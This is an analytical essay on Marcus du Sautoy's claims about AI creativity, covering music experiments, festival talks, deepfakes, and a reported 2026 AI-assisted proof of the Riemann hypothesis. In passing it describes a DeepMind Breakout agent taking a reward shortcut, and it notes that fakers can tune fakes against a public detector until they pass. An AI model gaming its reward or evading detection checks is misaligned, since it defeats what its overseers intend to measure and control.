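The Bach experiment can't support this, because its main rule barred the composer from collaborating with the machine on the notes. Du Sautoy's evidence came from jazz, where a musician had played with the Continuator, a system François Pachet and his team built at Sony's laboratory in Paris. It learns from a musician's playing which notes tend to follow a given sequence, then improvises in that style. Du Sautoy names the musician as Bernard Lubat in the notes to a podcast on the same subject. Lubat said the system showed him ideas that would have taken him years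 to develop, "yet everything it plays is unquestionably me".

Lubat's reaction is striking, but he is only one musician, and du Sautoy doesn't say whether he played any differently afterwards. The reaction also supports a narrower claim than the one about breaking habits. If the Continuator had learned from Lubat, it could show him more of what his own style allowed, but little from outside it. It could just as easily have reinforced a habit by playing it back to him.

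Laidlow's next piece is better evidence. For *Three Entistatios* (2019), he worked with software that imitated his own music instead of Bach's. Laidlow (2020), in *AI & Music*, says the program treated basic elements of music, such as structure and repetition, in such unexpected ways that he had to reconsider them. MuseNet also tended not to keep track of which instrument had the melody, so he wrote a melody that a saxophone and a trumpet share. The program's faults led him to new ideas, which suggests that a better imitator might have been less useful to him. He isn't a neutral witness, since AI was the subject of his doctorate, and nobody can know what he would have written without AI.

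A tool that helps each artist could still make their work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories, some unaided, some with one idea from the language model GPT-4, and some with up to five. Other people then rated the stories. The ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty, and writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most. But the assisted stories resembled one another more than the unaided ones did.

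GPT-4 is now an old model, and very short stories are a limited test. Go offers a longer test with experts. Professional players also improved after 2016, but their play may have become more alike. The evidence from both fields fits du Sautoy's claim that AI can help individuals, but it also suggests a loss of variety that he leaves out.

How much variety is lost probably depends on what the machine learned from. Doshi and Hauser's writers all used the same model, and Go players study with programs that tend to recommend the same strong moves. If a hundred musicians each trained a Continuator on their own playing, they would all get different suggestions and have much less reason to grow alike. Du Sautoy's example therefore largely avoids the problem. Most people who use AI today share a few general-purpose models, so they are closer to Doshi and Hauser's writers than to Lubat.

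## Festival talks in 2019 and how the framing changed by 2026

Du Sautoy gave versions of the same talk at festivals throughout 2019, and members of four audiences wrote short reports. These are weaker evidence than the transcript of the Oxford lecture, and three of the four appeared on the festivals' own websites, where harsh reviews are unlikely. But they record what some listeners learned from the talk.

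### Four reports of one talk

The first talk was at the Oxford Literary Festival on 1 April 2019, in the Sheldonian Theatre. Staff had told the audience to switch off their phones, but du Sautoy asked them to switch them back on so that they could vote. They tried to tell a real Rembrandt from an AI's, then did the same with Bach and Chopin. *May the Force Be with You* (2019), the festival's report, gives no vote counts. The reporter admitted that their notes looked "flat and lifeless" but said the talk itself felt like walking out of *Star Wars* in 1977. Earlier talks on AI had left the reporter depressed, but this one made them want to skip ahead 50 years.

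A report by the Hay Festival in Wales is calmer. It describes an upbeat, interactive talk in which du Sautoy told people not to fear technology and to think of AI as "a partnership or collaboration". The report is undated, but it almost certainly describes the 2019 festival, because Hay's archive lists du Sautoy's talk on *The Creativity Code* under that year. *Secret lives, myth, fake news and more at Hay* (Rhodes, 2019), a preview, gives the festival dates as 23 May to 2 June, so he was at Hay within a few days of the Oxford lecture.

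In October he spoke at the Watershed, an arts centre in Bristol. According to a review titled *Marcus du Sautoy*, opinion split "almost fifty-fifty" on every exhibit. That can't be quite right for the poems if, as the reviewer describes, the audience had to pick the one human poem out of three, because blind guesses would split into thirds.

The fourth report comes from the Jaipur Literature Festival, which also runs editions outside India. The audience voted by phone on a Rembrandt, some contemporary art and "some deeply suspect poetry", and usually spotted the machine's work but could not explain how. The place and date of this talk are uncertain. The festival's Doha edition ran from 12 to 14 December 2019. Neither du Sautoy nor Angela Saini, the journalist who introduced him, is among the speakers that Qatar National Library (2019) announced two weeks earlier or in the Jaipur Literature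 Festival's *Programme* for Doha, so the talk was probably part of another edition.

The Bristol and Jaipur audiences may not have differed as much as the reports suggest. If 165 people out of 300 recognise a machine's painting, one reporter can fairly call the vote nearly even and another can say the audience got it right. Without the counts, nobody can tell whether either audience was better at recognising the machine's work.

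Du Sautoy's argument hardly changed from talk to talk. All four reports mention the Rembrandt, those from Hay and Jaipur mention Boden's three conditions for creativity, and those from the Oxford festival and Jaipur mention the Harry Potter parody. The reporters drew very different conclusions, though. The Bristol reviewer thought the examples showed that AI had "surpassed human creativity", but an even vote shows at most that people couldn't tell the difference. The Hay reporter wrote that AI still had a long way to go in creativity and decision making. The Jaipur reporter enjoyed the Harry Potter parody but concluded from it that no AI novelist would be appearing at the festival soon.

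### Fear, bias and responsibility

Du Sautoy opened his Bristol talk by telling the audience that he had come to promote AI's exciting potential and would not add to the dystopian talk about technology. The reviewer heard sighs of relief but wasn't sure the audience left comforted. Later in the talk, he described watching a Black woman scientist present robots that failed to notice her until she put on a white mask.

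The story closely resembles the experience of Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who found at MIT that face-detection software detected her face only when she wore a white mask. The Bristol reviewer wrote that the robots had been "programmed to respond only to white males", but on du Sautoy's account of machine learning, it's more likely that nobody programmed them to do this. A face detector learns from example photographs, and if most of them show white men, it can work well for white men and badly for other people without anyone intending it.

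Move 37 came about in much the same way, and du Sautoy takes that as a reason to give the machine some credit. But people can be responsible for a result they didn't design if they could have checked for it, so the same reasoning would be a poor excuse for a company that tried to escape blame for its robots. Its engineers could have looked at the photographs and tested the robots on a wider range of faces.

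On a later podcast, unSILOed's *Understanding Human Creativity*, du Sautoy said that credit for creativity should ultimately go to the person who gave the machine its instructions. If he meant all programs, this contradicts what he says about move 37, but he may have meant only top-down programs, whose creativity he has always credited to the programmer.

The Bristol reviewer complained mainly about the guessing votes. Nearly every example of AI's success hid whether a person or a machine had made the work, to show how alike the two are. The reviewer objected that people are a flawed model to copy because they are prone to prejudice and error, and asked who was responsible for giving AI morals.

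This criticism of blind voting is weak, because a guessing game needs to hide the answer. It is much stronger against what happened when du Sautoy revealed the answers. Saying "a machine made this" leaves out the advertising agency behind the Next Rembrandt and the comedians who wrote the Harry Potter parody. If a work turned out to be plagiarised or offensive, those people would have to answer for it, but the audience would not have heard their names.

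By about 2024, public worry had shifted to fakes. In *Marcus du Sautoy*, an interview at the Jaipur festival, Anuja Agarwal asked him about deepfakes, and he called AI "a two-edged sword". He had lost much of his voice the year before, so he had trained an AI on his BBC recordings and typed what he wanted it to say. He also expected AI to protect people from fakes, because a system that can make them can very often spot them.

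Du Sautoy's talks help explain why that is less reassuring than it sounds. In a creative adversarial network, one program improves by learning what the other program accepts. Someone making fakes can use a detector the same way, adjusting each fake until it passes. A good public detector may catch careless fakers, but it may also help more careful people make fakes that go undetected.

### Whether art could show what it is like to be an AI

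According to the Jaipur report, du Sautoy also closed with an idea more ambitious than collaboration. He argued that people read and write novels to get inside other minds, and that the new AI is beginning to have an internal world we don't understand, so its art might give us a glimpse of what existence is like for it. He applied to AI the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it.

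"Internal world" could mean complicated internal states or conscious experience, and his suggestion depends on the second meaning. A neural network certainly has complicated internal states that its makers struggle to interpret, but the opacity of its code doesn't support the claim that it has experiences. A weather system is also complicated and hard to predict, and few people think it has experiences.

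Even if an AI had experiences, its art would be doubtful evidence of them if it had learned from human art. A language model trained on millions of poems about grief can write a moving poem about grief whether or not it feels anything, because it is trained to predict what people write. In the Hay report, du Sautoy makes a similar point, that AI relies on the information it has accessed. According to the notes to Joanna Penn's podcast The Creative Penn (2019), human stories could help train AIs to be more human. If they do, it will be harder to read the AIs' own stories as reports from a different kind of mind.

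Wittgenstein's remark also counts against du Sautoy's use of it. Wittgenstein thought, roughly, that language gets its meaning from a shared way of living, which people don't have with lions. If an AI's life were as foreign to ours as a lion's, both its speech and its art should be hard for us to understand. But language models write intelligible prose, which suggests that its meanings come from us.

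The objection doesn't show that an AI has no inner life, and it would be weaker if the system had learned nothing from people. AlphaGo Zero was close to such a system in Go. Professionals learned from its moves, but nobody learned from them what, if anything, the program experienced as it played.

Du Sautoy also discussed a more traditional treatment of the question, a novel in which a person imagines the machine's mind and readers know who that person is. According to the Hay Festival programme (2019), he interviewed the novelist Ian McEwan on 1 June 2019 about *Machines Like Me*, in which a man buys a synthetic human called Adam and ends up in a love triangle with him.

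### From *The Creativity Code* to *Blueprints*

Talks at Google's *The Creative Code to Thinking Better*, a video published on 24 June 2022, draws on both the 2019 book and *Thinking Better*, du Sautoy's book about mathematical shortcuts. The fullest account of the hour-long conversation is TwinMind's summary of the same name, which was written by an AI and may be wrong on details. According to the summary, a journalist who was depressed about what AI could do had prompted du Sautoy to look for a human strength. He settled on laziness, because people hate long work and so look for a clever way round it.

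Du Sautoy's example is the story of Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy had to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all make 101. There are 50 such pairs, so the total is 50 × 101, or 5,050. A computer could do the 99 additions without needing a shortcut.

One of du Sautoy's own favourite examples undermines this idea. The tunnel that DeepMind's program found in Breakout is a lazy strategy, but the program didn't need to be tired to find it. A system that learns from reward will take a shortcut whenever the shortcut scores better.

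He also talked about a paper that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians had published in *Nature* the previous December. In the part on knots, a neural network learned to predict one property of a knot from a list of others. When its predictions turned out to be good, the researchers examined which inputs it relied on most, which led them to a relationship they then proved. According to the summary, du Sautoy described a division of work in which people choose the problem, AI finds the pattern, and people prove that the connection holds.

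By 2024 he was making larger claims about what AI could create. In Research Features' *Unravelling the beauty of mathematics*, an interview at that year's Cheltenham Science Festival, he said that AI could generate original art, music and literature "that rivals human creativity". In 2019 he had told the Oxford audience that writing a novel was far beyond AI. He still concluded that AI would become "a powerful collaborator". He also listed "Should I be frightened about artificial intelligence?" among the questions the public would have to decide, although he had told people at Hay in 2019 not to be frightened. The interview covers his career and views but doesn't describe what he did on stage at Cheltenham.

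His next round of talks promoted *Blueprints* (2025), his book about the mathematical structures in human art. The University of Oxford's listing, also titled *Blueprints* (2025), has 13 entries for that year, including Intelligence Squared in London on 7 May, an Oxford public lecture on 21 May, Hay on 24 May and the Royal Institution on 17 October. The talks continued in 2026 at the Cambridge Festival on 28 March, and Pi Capital's *Blueprints* (2026) advertised a London breakfast on 22 September.

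The advertising for these talks focuses on people. The Royal Institution's description of *How mathematics shapes creativity* lists live music and examples ranging from stone circles to Le Corbusier's buildings and Radiohead. Neither that description nor the one for Intelligence Squared's *Marcus du Sautoy on How Mathematics Shapes Creativity* (2025) mentions AI. He may still have discussed AI on stage. Intelligence Squared released a recording and the Oxford lecture was released on YouTube, but no transcript of either appears to be public, and it remains unclear what, if anything, he said in them about language models. The Royal Institution event is his only clearly documented talk on creativity there, and it is unconfirmed whether he ever gave the *Creativity Code* talk at the institution.

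Before the Cambridge event, du Sautoy gave a written interview for the University of Cambridge's *Speaker Spotlight*, which doesn't mention AI. He said the human brain evolved to notice patterns because something symmetrical in a jungle is likely to be an animal that you can eat or that might eat you. This continues a theme from the 2019 talks.

Du Sautoy said artists have used randomness as a tool "to take them in new directions". He had earlier made a very similar claim about AI, that it could push people out of their habits. If dice can do this too, a musician who finds new ideas with an AI hasn't shown that the AI contributed much beyond being unpredictable. A fair test would compare work by artists given AI suggestions with work by artists given random ones, but du Sautoy's talks don't include one.

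### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

For du Sautoy personally, mathematics was always the most important test of whether AI could be creative. In the lecture published by the University of Oxford (2019), he joked that people imagine him doing long division to lots of decimal places, and that if they were right, his computer would already have put him out of a job. The description of his talk at the National Math Festival in the United States earlier that month included the question of whether algorithms could help mathematicians "see more deeply" into hard problems. On unSILOed, he said that mathematicians use the word creativity as "a kind of protective shield" against the idea that a computer could do their work.

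In November 2026 an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the subject of du Sautoy's book *The Music of the Primes*. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

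Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge says that he steered the search, starting from an easier version of the problem, and that Claude contributed a decisive idea late in the argument. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

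No public response from du Sautoy had turned up by early December. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) made a comparison du Sautoy might have made, writing in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this could be mathematics' "Move 37 moment".

Under Boden's criterion the proof is plainly new. It was also surprising, and Plus' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) calls it one of AI-assisted mathematics' biggest achievements, "or should we say shocks". But while the commentators in Seoul gasped at a particular move they could see on the board, most mathematicians were surprised that a proof existed at all, since nobody has read through the 17 million lines. Claude's late suggestion to Alpöge is probably the closer parallel to move 37.

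People disagree most about its value. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. The code falls short by that standard. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", which gives their complaint some support.

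The word "empty" is too strong, though. For decades mathematicians have published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption. That is valuable even if nobody ever enjoys the proof. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case if they mean that the proof lacks the kind of value du Sautoy cares about. He has always described good mathematics as something that moves the reader, with a moment when everything falls into place, and nobody can yet get that experience from 17 million lines of code.

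Physics World reports that a language model solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had worked on for 60 years. They had followed Erdős in treating it as a question about probability. The model took a different approach and produced a correct proof less than a page long. The article compares it to what Erdős called "Proofs from The Book", meaning the most elegant ones. In 2022, du Sautoy had presented this sort of shortcut as a human speciality.

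His argument that mathematics consists largely of choices has survived better. At Google, according to TwinMind's summary, he compared a collection of every true statement to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book. Neither proof tests the ability to choose from such a collection, because people had already chosen the problems. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and Alpöge had wanted to solve it since he was a student. A harder test would be for an AI to pose a question that mathematicians found interesting enough to spend years on. Du Sautoy seems open to this, since he also suggested, according to the same summary, that an AI could learn taste by studying all the theorems people have thought worthwhile.

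The division of labour he described in 2022, in which AI would find the pattern and people would supply the proof, has changed more. With the Riemann hypothesis, a person chose the problem and guided the search, Claude did much of the proving, and people now have to work out what the proof means. The mathematician Terence Tao had argued for something like this in a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", explaining a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof".
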